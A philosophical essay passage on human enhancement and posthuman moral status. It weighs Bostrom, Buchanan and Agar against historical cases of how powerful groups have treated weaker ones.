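Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that some group is always at risk from another, and that modern societies deal with this through laws and institutions that don't depend on everyone having equal abilities. Strong and clever people already live peacefully among people who are neither, and the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up and kill the shortest 10%, though in principle they could. He also doubts that there would be two distinct species. He expects a continuum of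 people with different enhancements, overlapping with the unenhanced.

The example of height is less reassuring than it seems, because tall people don't think of themselves as a group and don't control the army. Skin colour also varies continuously, yet several American states passed laws that classed a person with any known African ancestor as black. People can draw a sharp line across a continuum when they benefit from it. Institutions have also failed the weak. American states used courts and hospitals to sterilise more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many because officials judged them feeble-minded.

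Bostrom makes a stronger argument about moral status, the basic respect that others owe a being. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that infants, disabled people or ordinary humans might lose some of their status if people recognised new kinds of enhanced person. Bostrom answers that some groups can gain moral status without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people. The historical record supports him, but those groups could strike, petition, fight or give evidence in court. Humans might have no such means of pressing their case with posthumans.

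Bostrom says that anyone who makes a being so capable that a few like it could take over the planet must ensure that it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic ones. He doesn't rely on institutions or the continuum in this case. He and Annas therefore agree that the extreme case is dangerous, but they disagree about whether it justifies banning the earlier steps. A ban on inheritable changes would also stop parents from using them to protect their children against disease.

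### Could posthumans outrank persons?

Annas feared that posthumans would wrongly think themselves superior. It would be more unsettling if they were right, but Buchanan denied this possibility in 2009 and again in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He treats personhood as a threshold. A being that can respond to reasons and answer for its actions is a person, and all persons have the same moral status however far above the threshold they are. Similarly, a voter who knows ten times as much about politics as her neighbour still gets one vote. Buchanan adds that nobody has explained what a status higher than a person's would be.

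The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that we shouldn't expect to be able to explain what would make a posthuman's life matter more than ours. A mouse can't grasp why a person's life matters more than its own, and we may be in the same position with posthumans. Most people believe that a stone has no moral status, a mouse has some, and a person has more. Agar sees no reason to think the series ends with us.

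Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save several, but many accept that scientists may kill monkeys to develop a vaccine. If Agar is right, beings of higher moral status than persons, which he calls "post-persons", might be equally entitled to sacrifice persons for something important to them. He concludes that we shouldn't create post-persons, because nobody suffers by never coming into existence, whereas existing persons could lose a great deal.

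Agar's series is suggestive, but three steps are too few to establish a law, and a person, unlike a mouse, can object. If sacrificing someone is wrong because she has her own life to lead and can refuse to have it used, then a cleverer being has no more of that protection than she does, even if she can't do its mathematics. Infants can't refuse either, though, and Buchanan's threshold has notorious trouble with them. Still, even if posthumans had higher status, that wouldn't by itself reduce what they owed us, just as we can think that people matter more than dogs and still think it wrong to torture a dog.

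What posthumans believed about moral status would matter more to humans than whether those beliefs were true. Porter notes that transhumanists oppose any species-based test of personhood because humans and posthumans could each use it to exclude the other. Buchanan thinks that enhanced people might come to believe, wrongly, that they were superior. He also worries that they might run an economy too complicated for anyone else to take part in. People shut out of that economy could keep their full moral status but lose everything that had made others respect it.

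### How much one species can tell us

Most of the improvement in the treatment of weak people has happened since about 1750, only ten or eleven generations ago. Countries also did not all change their minds independently. Britain used treaties, payments and gunboats to press other states to give up the slave trade, so dozens of abolitions may count as a handful of independent events. If the abolition campaign in London had failed, the whole record might look different.

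Wealth, literacy and the strength of states grew along with power, so historians can't isolate the effect of power on how people treated the weak. Countries outlawed slavery as their power grew, which shows that more power doesn't always make people treat the weak worse. But it doesn't reliably make them treat the weak better either, since the number of animals kept in crates didn't fall as the countries that keep them grew rich.

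The most important difference between past and future may be which arguments the weak can use. Slaveholders and conquerors said that their victims were naturally inferior, and reformers could answer that this was false. A naturalist who spent four weeks on the Chatham Islands in 1841 found the enslaved Moriori "not at all deficient in intellect". Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, refuted the claim of inferiority through the ability he showed in his speeches. Humans couldn't give posthumans that answer, because humans really would be inferior in ability. They would have to rely on the argument Jeremy Bentham made for animals in 1789, that what matters is whether a being can suffer. Although it is a good argument, people kill far more animals now than they did then.
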